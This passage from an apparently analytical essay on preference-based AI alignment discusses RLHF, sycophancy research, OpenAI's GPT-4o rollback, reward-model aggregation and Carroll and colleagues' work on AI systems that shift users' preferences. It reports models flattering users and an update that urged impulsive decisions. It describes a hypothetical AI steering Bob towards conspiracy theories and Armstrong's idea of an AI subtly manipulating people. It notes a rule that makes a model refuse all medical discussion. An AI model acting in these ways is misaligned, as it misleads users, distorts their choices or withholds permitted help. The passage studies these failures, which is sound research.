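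Zhi-Xuan replied that such an agent might look complete once it had committed to a plan, but would then have to rank something other than courses of events. Zhi-Xuan also acknowledged that Thornley had described cases like Gillen's as a limitation of his own proposal. Gillen first claimed that Thornley's and Petersen's rules behave very differently, but later said he had misread Thornley. Zhi-Xuan and Gillen didn't reach agreement on the main question.

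Gillen's example is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build an AI that keeps its gaps, but less of a problem for the claim that models of people should include gaps. People can rarely bind themselves to choose music exactly 44.4% of the time, and nobody is likely to offer Leila a carefully designed series of trades. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that for many utility functions, no agent could work out the best choices in a reasonable time, so a person with limited time may do better without trying to maximise a utility function.

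Even if a perfectly rational Leila would fill the gap, the argument doesn't determine how. She could rank music above both versions of the law job, below both or between them, and each ranking would protect her from the dealer. A designer who wants to build an assistant around a utility function for Leila must either ask her to choose a ranking or choose one for her. If the designer chooses and puts law first, the assistant may steer her towards law before she has formed any preference for it.

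A more modest defence is that people can often rank their options within a particular task. Leila may be unable to compare law with music but still easily compare two clarinets by price and tone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a utility function can be suitable for a limited task like this. The difficulty returns if a designer adds up the scores from different tasks, because the total again ranks everything against everything else. A system that tries to increase the total also has a reason to steer the user towards tasks on which it can easily score well.

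### What gaps do not explain

A defender of preferences could answer the objection that people's preferences have gaps by adopting partial orders, but a partial order can still omit why someone has a gap. Nielsen and Rigotti mention a customer who can't choose between two insurance policies. She may not know how likely she is to fall ill, or how much risk she is willing to bear. Information about illness could help her with the first problem but not the second, so two customers with the same partial ranking could need different help.

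Having several values doesn't always leave gaps in a person's ranking, either. Ana, for example, weighed three values and still ranked the charity above the firm. A utility function could represent that ranking exactly and still omit her reasons for it. So the objection that preferences represent values poorly would stand even if every experiment had found that people could rank all their options.

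## What systems trained on preferences learn

A list of preferences can be enough to train a useful system even if it leaves out people's reasons. Almost a decade of results now shows what systems learn from such lists. Some results support those who defend using preferences, while others are serious failures. For each failure, we need to ask whether better data would have prevented it or whether it comes from relying on preferences at all.

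### What comparisons have achieved

In 2017, people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which they couldn't demonstrate themselves, by comparing its attempts. OpenAI used much the same method for language in InstructGPT, which it described in early 2022. It started from GPT-3, a model trained only to continue text, which often ignored what a user had asked for. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's own, and OpenAI trained the model on both. Raters then preferred its answers to those of an equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

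These figures measure what the training aimed at, so they don't show whether the raters' preferences were a good guide to anything else. OpenAI's results on invented facts are more informative. On tasks where the model should have used only the information in a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. OpenAI achieved this lower rate without having to write a program that could recognise an invented fact.

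Smart and colleagues quote OpenAI's researchers as saying they had aligned the model with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mainly contractors and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values.

Developers can now train models on mathematics and programming by checking the answers automatically. They have no such check for whether advice is considerate or an explanation is clear, so they still rely on judgements by people, or by models that stand in for them. Raters are also most likely to disagree in these cases.

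### Whether raters reward flattery

Language models tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. A common explanation is that raters prefer responses that agree with them, and that models learn this preference from the raters' comparisons.

Researchers tested this explanation in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), using comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. They described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful and whether it matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a simple statistical model to predict from these features which answer the rater had chosen. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices it hadn't seen, roughly as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

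The raters somewhat favoured answers that matched the user's views, other things being equal. They also favoured truthful answers. A model trained on these comparisons therefore learns both to agree with the user and to be truthful, and these aims conflict whenever the user is wrong.

Agreeing with a user isn't a fault when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) tries to separate deserved agreement from flattery. A language model classified each user's claim, for example as valid, contested or refuted, and scored each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the claim) to 6 (explicitly endorses it). Its classifications matched the majority view of three of the researchers in 92% of 299 test cases.

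The analysis covers 41,783 graded examples from three datasets. In HH-RLHF, paid raters chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. On Chatbot Arena, people voted on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, which was designed to study differences in values, annotators from five countries chose among four answers. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more, equally or less agreeable than the alternative.

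| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (more minus less) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

The raters' preference for agreeable answers was weak, and much of it was reasonable. In HH-RLHF, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer was 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim and only 3.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about morality or a personal relationship. Chatbot Arena showed the reverse, with a gap of 14.2 points for valid factual claims and 23.4 points for invalid moral or personal ones. In Community Alignment, annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when the moral claim was invalid.

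High stakes made no consistent difference either. From low to high stakes, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF.

These differences suggest that much of the fault lies in how developers collect the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative raters and checking before training that a dataset doesn't reward agreeing with users when they need correcting. Someone who defends preferences as a starting point can accept both recommendations.

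But a small bias in the data can have a large effect once a system optimises for it. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer in HH-RLHF won 35.5 / (35.5 + 24.9), or about 59%, of the time. If the answers differed in nothing else, a reward model would score the more agreeable one ln(35.5 / 24.9) ≈ 0.35 higher. A reward model that couldn't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones would add this bonus to agreeable answers in every conversation. The language model could then raise its score by always agreeing, although no rater wanted that.

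Better comparisons may not be enough either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 trained models the same messages with and without a description of the user. Placing a matching description directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by almost 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation with a different user also increased it, while a long analytical text reduced it slightly. The researchers hadn't retrained the models, so the increase came from how the models used the description. Earlier preference training may have taught them to use it that way, but the researchers didn't test this.

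### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions.

OpenAI explained the failure in early May. It had combined several changes that had each looked helpful alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

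Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update. It later said this had been the wrong decision.

A defender of preferences can reasonably blame the choice of data. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer when she read it, perhaps before she had acted on it or checked whether it was true. Training with rewards doesn't always produce flattery, since the main reward signal had restrained it until OpenAI weakened that signal.

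Critics can reply that more data of the same kind would not have revealed the problem, since users in the trial also liked the new version. The testers' unease was about how an assistant ought to behave. But the users who complained after the release were also expressing a preference. They had seen how the model behaved across many conversations and preferred the old version. So the case counts against relying on momentary approval, but not against every use of preferences.

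### A ranking that nobody holds

Even careful raters can distort a reward model if they apply different standards. Suppose Omar asks an AI system about his seriously flawed plan to open a café. The developer shows raters three possible answers, two at a time, and asks which of the two is more helpful. The frank answer lists the flaws bluntly, the tactful one explains them gently, and the flattering one doesn't mention them.

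60% of raters take "helpful" to mean informative, and rank the answers frank, tactful, flattering. The other 40% take it to mean supportive, and rank them tactful, flattering, frank. Pooling their choices gives these results:

- Frank beats tactful 60% of the time.
- Frank beats flattering 60% of the time.
- Tactful beats flattering every time.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a standard reward model ranks answers by how often each wins on average, assuming unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. For the three answers, the averages are:

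- Tactful: (40% + 100%) / 2 = 70%
- Frank: (60% + 60%) / 2 = 60%
- Flattering: (40% + 0%) / 2 = 20%

The reward model therefore ranks the answers tactful, frank, flattering, which isn't the ranking of either group.

The tactful answer may be a good compromise, but the developer didn't choose this method of compromising and may not know that the raters disagreed. The result also depends on which answers are in the data. If the developer had left out the flattering answer, which no rater put first, the frank answer would have beaten the tactful one by 60% to 40%.

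Raters can exploit this. Suppose those who want information pretend to prefer the flattering answer to the tactful one. The frank answer still averages 60%, but the flattering answer now averages (40% + 60%) / 2 = 50% and the tactful answer (40% + 40%) / 2 = 40%. These raters have moved their first choice, the frank answer, to the top by misreporting their second choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive is well known from voting theory.

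### Strong needs and weak preferences

Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Most come from richer families and would rather read about something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less.

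Suppose 80% of users are richer and lose 1 unit of benefit by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units because they learn how to pay for college. Mentioning the grant then has an average benefit of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 units. But 80% of the comparisons go against mentioning it, so the reward model gives responses that do so a lower score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the student's income in the Pell Grant example. They prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average benefit from comparisons, even with unlimited data. The reward model still gets this ranking right if the hidden differences act like random noise that affects every answer in the same way. The example violates this condition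 because income affects how users feel about one answer much more than about others.

The company could ask users to rate how much the information matters to them. It would then have to assume that a rating of 20 means the same to every student, which is a familiar problem in adding up benefits across people.

In both examples, the users and raters have clear preferences. The problem is that the preferences are pooled without recording the reasons for them. The company could avoid this by recording each student's income and showing different answers to students with different incomes. This would still be a preference-based method, but the company would have to realise that income mattered, and the obvious way to find out is to ask users why they preferred one answer to another.

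### Helpful and harmless

Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for the same problem in HH-RLHF. In half of its comparisons, raters chose the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. Developers who train a reward model on both halves together usually don't label each comparison with the standard the rater used.

The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. They measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They also measured how well each model predicted raters' choices between helpful answers to ordinary questions.

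| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Correct about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness was no better than chance at recognising a helpful answer. The model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness still preferred a quarter of the harmful answers, apparently because they were much more helpful than a refusal.

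Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that raters judged the answer differently. In one version, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were mixed, so the method detected the mixture without any labels.

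A developer can then judge each answer cautiously, by the bottom of its range. In the first version, this reduced the share of harmful answers the model preferred from 30.5% to 20.3%, but lowered its accuracy by two percentage points. In a second version, the share fell from 32.1% to 13.4% without making the model worse at recognising helpful answers.

This is good evidence that preference-based methods can repair some of their own failures. However, from a wide range a developer can learn only that raters disagree, not what they disagree about. Being cautious is also the developer's choice. Caution works well when the options are a harmful answer and a refusal, but in the college example it might remove the information about the grant, because the richer students' low scores would pull down the bottom of its range.

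### An audit of the research

Smart and colleagues found that 79% of 94 papers on value alignment neither defined nor described values. This is worrying because researchers need some idea of what a reward model should learn to notice when it has learned the wrong thing.

Smart and colleagues started with 576 papers, published from 2016 to 2024, that cited four influential papers on human feedback. They ranked these by number of citations and discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Two of the researchers read each of the remaining 94 papers and answered 13 questions about it. They judged that 90% of the papers treated values as measurable and that 91% didn't say whose values they meant. Only 29 papers said how many people had rated the model's answers.

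The questions were hard to answer consistently. The annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.22, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or principles, with a kappa of 0.47. They discussed some of their disagreements but left others unresolved. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general picture.

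The sample also includes no work from after 2024. Some of the papers may not have needed a definition, since someone who invents a faster way to fit a reward model can leave others to decide what the model should measure. The audit's findings are more of a problem for the field if everyone leaves that decision to someone else.

### A trial of the moral graph

Critics of preferences have also tested some alternatives. One of the most developed comes from Klingefjord and colleagues, who define values as criteria people use in meaningful choices. They recruited 500 people to represent Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Each person chose one of three questions to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on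 6 January 2021.

The language model GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If someone answered with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked what good thing the rule protected, or when she had lived by it. It then summarised each participant's value on a card, which the participant could edit. One card described helping a person to find others with more wisdom and life experience. The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants, including some who had begun with slogans.

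Participants then read short stories, also written by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, Klingefjord and colleagues added an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop of circular judgements. To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. A value scores well if arrows lead to it from other values that score well.

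The process took participants about 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89% said they felt well represented, and the same share thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. The method also gave weight to relevant experience that a simple vote would have missed. Women who had had or considered an abortion mentioned informed autonomy more often than any other value. As more people took part, that value rose in the PageRank results but fell slightly in a count of direct votes.

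Klingefjord and colleagues also checked whether the values applied beyond the question that had prompted them. Participants saw cards from all three questions and picked those that would be wise for their own question. They picked 38.2% of the cards written for their question and 38.3% of the cards written for the other two. This may mean that the values carry over well to new situations, or that the cards were so general that they suited almost any question.

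The stories are the weakest part of the study. Klingefjord and colleagues told GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. One could test for this by showing other participants an equally persuasive story in which the change goes the other way. If those participants approved of the reversed change too, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's writing more than people's values.

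The study shows that people can describe their values in this form and tend to like the result. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a system on the graph for later, so the study does not show what such a system would do. A proposal on the funding site Manifund promised a dataset, a trained model and an academic paper within four to six months.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* followed in 2024. It is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that marks which parts of its answers reflect which values. Its developers generated the training conversations by prompting a language model to work out what mattered in each situation and answer accordingly. According to its documentation, the model has no accompanying paper, so it adds little evidence about whether starting from values works better.

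### Training on written principles

AI companies have moved away from human comparisons in a simpler way, by writing down how a model should behave. Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022, in which a language model judges answers by a list of principles. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave and whose instructions they should prioritize.

Anyone can read written principles and object to them, which is harder to do with a large set of comparisons, but the principles can be vague. In 2023, Anthropic tried to write a constitution from statements that members of the public submitted and voted on. Klingefjord and colleagues list "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice" among those that won support. The first gives a model little guidance, and the second would rule out many of the things people use chatbots for.

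Edelman and colleagues add that principles can interact in ways their writers don't expect. A developer might respond to a harmful answer by adding "but be safe", only for the model to refuse to discuss medicine at all. They also describe how an AI moderator with a rule against slurs might ban members of a minority who use such a word for themselves. In both cases, the system has the rule but not the reason for it. The critics make much the same complaint about preferences, and putting values into words doesn't by itself answer it.

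Principles don't necessarily prevent flattery either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with rubrics, which are written criteria that a language model uses to grade answers. They started with 3,602 values that other researchers had found in real conversations with an AI system, and searched for 20, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a grader favour sycophantic answers. For each value, they trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, once with a rubric that emphasised the value and once with a rubric that played it down.

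After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on the emphasised rubrics agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. The effect was modest, and the researchers had picked the values because they might cause trouble. When they picked values at random, some rubrics increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that a rubric built on an admirable value can teach sycophancy, but not that rubrics usually do.

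### How comparisons return

Developers who start from principles still tend to use comparisons in training. In constitutional AI, a judging model compares pairs of answers, and developers train the final model on these comparisons. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible answers.

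Values-based projects also train models on ratings or comparisons of answers. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest training a model on their graph of values by having people or a language model rate how well each answer fits the leading value, or by ranking answers by where the values behind them sit in the graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute trained WiseLLama-8B partly with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

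A model trained with a rubric can still learn from comparisons between answers, even though the grader scores each answer separately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a training method called GRPO, which generates several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

These comparisons have a different origin from a rater's choices, so all this does not prove that nobody can do without preferences. Suppose a grader prefers the tactful answer about Omar's café because of a written principle to be honest without being unkind. The grader derives its comparison from the principle, so if someone asks why the tactful answer is better, the developer can point to the principle. The developer has no such explanation when a rater simply clicks on the tactful answer.

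Comparisons can be a convenient format for training without being primitive in any of the three senses. Training requires a signal of which answers to make more likely, and a ranking provides this whatever it was based on. The critics' objection applies to treating the ranking as if it needed no further explanation or evidence.

Comparisons that come from principles still depend partly on human preferences. The grader's interpretation of a word like "unkind" comes from human writing and, in many cases, from earlier training on people's comparisons. Developers also need a way to find out when a principle is bad, and the most natural one is to show people the resulting answers and ask whether they approve.

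### Testing rankings against reasons

None of the studies described here directly tests whether someone's reasons predict what she would endorse in a new situation better than her rankings alone do. Edelman and colleagues list as an open question whether values collected with their methods can reliably guide an AI system in ways users would endorse. An experiment could answer it roughly as follows.

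Researchers would ask several hundred people to each compare 40 pairs of answers to requests for personal advice. They would then randomly divide the participants into two groups. For the next half hour, one group would compare more pairs while the other explained their earlier choices. Both groups would get the same amount of time because explanations are slower to collect, and a developer could use that time to gather more comparisons instead.

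A language model would then predict each person's judgements about new cases from her record. Some cases would resemble the original pairs. In others, the likely reasons for her earlier choices would support different judgements, as Ana's and Omar's did when the firm offered remote work. The researchers should also fit an ordinary reward model to the comparisons, in case the language model uses them poorly.

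The participants would judge the new cases without seeing any predictions. They would then read the best arguments on each side, wait a week and judge the cases again. The aim would be to predict the second judgement, since both sides of the debate care more about what people endorse after thinking than about their hasty choices.

The experiment also needs to account for participants inventing their reasons. For some participants in the second group, the researchers could swap in the explanations of another person who made the same choices. As a hypothetical example, suppose the model correctly predicts 58% of judgements in the difficult cases from comparisons alone, and 70% when it also has the person's own reasons. If it still gets 69% with someone else's reasons, it has mostly learned about the subject from them, but if it falls back to 59%, the person's own reasons contain information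 about that individual.

Explaining a choice might also change what people think. Someone who has just said she values honesty may feel obliged to favour the honest answer in the next case, which would make her reasons look more predictive than they are. The researchers could check for this by testing whether people who gave reasons judged the new cases differently, on average, from those who only made comparisons.

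If reasons helped only in difficult cases, developers could keep using comparisons for routine questions and ask for explanations when a system was about to do something unfamiliar. If reasons didn't help even in those cases, the claim that preferences are poor evidence would be much weaker, though critics could still argue that preferences lack the authority to guide an AI.

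## Whether satisfying preferences is the right aim

A system could infer everyone's preferences correctly and still be wrong to satisfy them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, distinguish the technical problem of making an AI act on a chosen set of values from the normative problem of choosing those values. They accept that preferences are easier to measure and represent than moral ideals, but point out that this doesn't make preferences the right target.

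If preferences are normatively primitive, an outcome is worth pursuing because people prefer it. This is hard to accept when people have learned to want too little, when they want to hurt someone, or when the AI itself has changed what they want.

### Learning to want less

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe how people unknowingly adjust their preferences to what they can get. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum similarly worried that people who have lived for years in poverty or under oppression may stop wanting things they have no hope of getting.

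Suppose Rosa's parents took her out of school at eleven and sent only her brothers on to secondary school. At thirty, she says she doesn't want to study. Her city uses an AI system to divide 100 hours of free tuition between Rosa and a neighbour whose family always expected her to go to university. Rosa values each hour at 1 unit and the neighbour values it at 3. A system that maximises total value will give the neighbour all 100 hours. Rosa gets none because the way her parents treated her taught her to expect so little.

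A pianist who injures her hand and comes to love composing has also adjusted to what is possible, but few people would want an assistant to discount her new preference. Elster's distinction between unconscious adjustment and deliberately shaping one's own desires helps with some cases, but the pianist may not have chosen to love composing either. To explain why Rosa's case is worse, we would probably say that her parents treated her unfairly or that education would be good for her, and we can't infer either claim from her ranking of options.

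### Preferences for other people's harm

The earlier example of the colleague who wants someone to fail raises a further problem when an AI acts for many people. The best-known argument for adding up their preferences is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that each person satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the AI does too, and that the AI prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. If people also share the same beliefs, the AI's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

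U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Harsanyi argued for equal weights, on the grounds that someone who didn't know which of these people she would be should consider herself equally likely to be any of them.

Suppose a video humiliates a schoolboy. He loses 60 units of utility if a website promotes it, and 10,000 viewers each gain 0.01 from watching him suffer. The viewers' gains add up to 100, so with equal weights the AI should promote the video. The boy's preference counts, but it can be outweighed if enough viewers each enjoy his suffering a little.

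Harsanyi himself wanted to leave sadistic, envious and malicious preferences out of the sum. He thought we take other people's preferences into account out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person doesn't oblige us to help him hurt another. This is a sensible reason, but it explains why preferences matter by appealing to something else, goodwill.

A defender of preference satisfaction could try to justify excluding malicious preferences by appealing only to what people prefer. Armstrong, who would also remove such preferences before combining people's utility functions, thinks there are strong game-theoretic reasons to do so. Most people might get more of what they want if everyone's malicious preferences were ignored, since anyone can become a victim. But a committed sadist might not, and we would still think it right to ignore his malicious preferences.

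*Position* (2026), whose full title calls for aligning AI "to our aspirations, not our flaws", goes further by proposing a non-negotiable minimum standard. It accepts that this standard would rule out a vast range of actual human preferences, including some that are coherent and locally accepted.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Rosa and the cruel viewers had their preferences before any AI was involved. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies what happens when a system can change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. Russell, a co-author, had already warned that a machine trained to satisfy people's future preferences has a reason to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

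Their formal model extends the usual reinforcement learning model. At each step t, the person is in a state of mind θₜ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state of mind has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can affect which state comes next. The same action can therefore be good according to one of her reward functions and bad according to another.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially hates the idea and scores it at −100. If the AI does it anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores any further exposure at +100. When the AI stops, he returns to his original state. Let us say that doing nothing always scores 0, and compare two plans for the next three days:

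| Whose preferences count | Three days of conspiracies | Three days of nothing | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Bob's on each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 | Show conspiracies |
| Bob's at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 | Show conspiracies |

In symbols, the AI maximises the sum over H steps of R(θ₀, aₜ) under the first rule, R(θₜ, aₜ) under the second and R(θ_H, aₜ) under the third. Here aₜ is the AI's action at step t, counting from 0, and θ_H is the person's state of mind after the last action.

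Judging the AI by Bob's current preferences rewards it for changing them if it has enough time. Over H days, the conspiracies score −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2), so they become worthwhile on the third day. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible states of mind, where the change from one to the other is permanent. If the person's average reward can be higher after the change than before it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. Judging the AI by Bob's final preferences is worse, because it gives the AI a reason to convert him even if it has only one day.

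Judging by Bob's initial preferences seems safer, but whether it is depends on when the AI learns them. If he is already a conspiracy theorist at that point, the AI will keep him one, and if he recovers by chance, it will draw him back in. Retraining the AI later may not help, because by then Bob will ask for more of the same.

An AI that aims to satisfy someone's initial preferences can even have a reason to change that person. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even though it won't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life, scoring it −10 at every step. If only his initial preferences count, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there.

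### The same numbers with a different story

Most of us would side with the original Bob. In another version of the story, the AI nags Bob to go running instead. He hates the first run, but within a day or two he loves running and is glad of the nagging. Many people would now side with the later Bob, even though the table is the same. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical description may not determine which preferences should count. We also need to know more about the change, such as whether it made Bob healthier or left him believing falsehoods.

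Designers of existing systems have, in effect, already chosen among these rules. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to the rule about current preferences, because they use clicks, which reflect what a user wants at the moment of clicking. RLHF is closer to judging by final preferences, because raters judge an answer after reading it, and a model can do well by flattering them or hiding information. A developer who learns a reward model once and then trains a system for long conversations relies on something like initial preferences. These comparisons are approximate. The examples are tiny and use invented numbers, so they show that each rule can fail, but not how often real systems would.

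Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. It rules out slow forms of influence, and Bob's conversion is no longer worthwhile if the AI considers only one day of his current preferences. But clickbait attracts clicks immediately and annoys people later, so a short-sighted system will use clickbait that a more far-sighted one might avoid. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

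Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules. The most cautious allows the AI to act only if every version of the person it could bring about would consider the result at least as good as doing nothing. For Bob, the only option left is doing nothing. The rule would also stop the AI from nagging him to run. They find that every rule either permits influence that seems objectionable or is too cautious to be practical. They are still somewhat hopeful, since people manage to help their friends acceptably without having solved this problem.

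### Limits on influence

An AI that never influenced anyone's preferences would be of little use as a teacher or a therapist. Holding people to the preferences they had at one moment isn't a good alternative either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system that does this will become steadily less aligned as people and their society change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that a system should follow legitimate changes in people's moral preferences and perhaps ignore others, which requires understanding why the preferences changed. When someone reverses a judgement, the new one probably deserves to count if she weighed all the information, but it may not if she changed her mind because she had stopped reading half of it.

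Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to turn this idea into rules. They describe preferences as having layers, from passing wants through practical goals to a person's identity and values. The AI would try to improve the person's wellbeing, subject to five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** it should not set these layers against one another.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should approve, at the end, of what happened.
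- **Bounded influence:** it should not change her preferences too much or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- **Empowerment:** the less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

We can test these on Bob. The endorsement rule doesn't protect him, because the AI asks for his approval after it has converted him, and by then he approves. The rule about factual beliefs does protect him, since the conspiracy theories are false. But an AI can change people without misinforming them. Kanwal and Tran give the example of a recommender system that shows someone more and more short, exciting videos until she no longer has the patience for anything longer. She might approve of this at the end and have no false beliefs, so most of the work falls to the limit on influence. In simplified notation,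 the limit is:

Δₜ = d(θₜ with the AI, θₜ under a baseline), with Δₜ ≤ δ at every step and Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … ≤ B

Here d measures how far apart two sets of preferences are, δ is the largest difference allowed at any one step, and B is the total allowed over time. Someone has to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that it might be minimal intervention in some contexts, and that it could be a human tutor for an educational system.

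If the baseline is no intervention, the rule also protects preferences that we might want to change. It would limit how far an AI could raise Rosa's expectations, just as it limits how far an AI could shorten a viewer's attention span. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this problem for preferences shaped by addiction or discrimination. They don't claim that their five rules are uniquely correct, and they accept that someone must still decide which changes count as improvements. Their proposal makes these decisions easier to see and debate, but no one has tested it on real people yet.

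### Steering people towards their own preferences

Armstrong's procedure for constructing a utility function raises a subtler form of the problem. He expects that if an AI told people what they really preferred, almost everyone would say "no", simply because they dislike having values imposed on them. He suggests that people might be more willing to accept the function if they helped construct it. He also says that designers who were confident the function was fairly safe might want the AI to subtly "manipulate" the person's preferences towards it.

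A reader asked why the AI should do this rather than let people change the function whenever they thought they wanted something else. People might learn in time that changing it on a whim doesn't serve them well, but if they discovered that the AI was manipulating them, they would probably trust it less and rebel more.

Besides the reader's objection about trust, there is a problem with evidence. A person's refusal to accept the function may be stubbornness, or it may be a sign that the designers made a bad choice in constructing it. If the AI steers her until she agrees, the designers lose their best chance of finding out which, and her agreement would be no better evidence than Bob's.

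### What people would want if they knew more

Defenders can reply that these examples count only against satisfying whatever people happen to want. Harsanyi thought that only a person's "true" preferences matter, the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a suitable frame of mind. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed a related account in 1986. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids, and Railton held that this is what makes clear fluids good for him.

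Aiming at informed preferences works well for Lonnie, and for Romeo, who would not take the poison if he knew that Juliet was alive. It also seems to work for Bob, if accurate information would lead him to give up his conspiracy theories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that it is a partial solution, and suggest that an AI could also estimate what people would want after thinking harder about what they value.

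Information doesn't resolve Derek's case, however. He already knows that poetry won't make him happy, and he wants to write it anyway. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it, even though he will still know everything he knew before. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when people's values change in this way, their later preferences may be no better informed than their earlier ones. Information doesn't reliably remove cruel preferences either, since a sadist may know exactly how much his victim suffers. Harsanyi had to exclude malicious preferences separately.

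Even when information does change someone's mind, the result can depend on how she receives it. A patient might refuse an operation after watching a film of it but accept it after reading the survival statistics, even though both are accurate. A designer who wants the patient's informed preference has to decide how vivid the information should be, what order to present it in and what counts as a suitable frame of mind. Carroll and colleagues likewise say that any attempt to single out one "correct" reward function requires a normative choice.

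A defender could also let the person choose how her preferences are idealised, but people's standards for good reasoning can change too. The original Bob trusts encyclopedias, while Bob the conspiracy theorist trusts only his own research. Each would recommend a method of reflection that leads back to his own opinions. We can reject the conspiracy theorist's method because it is a bad way to find out the truth, but then we are relying on a standard of good reasoning and not on Bob's preferences.

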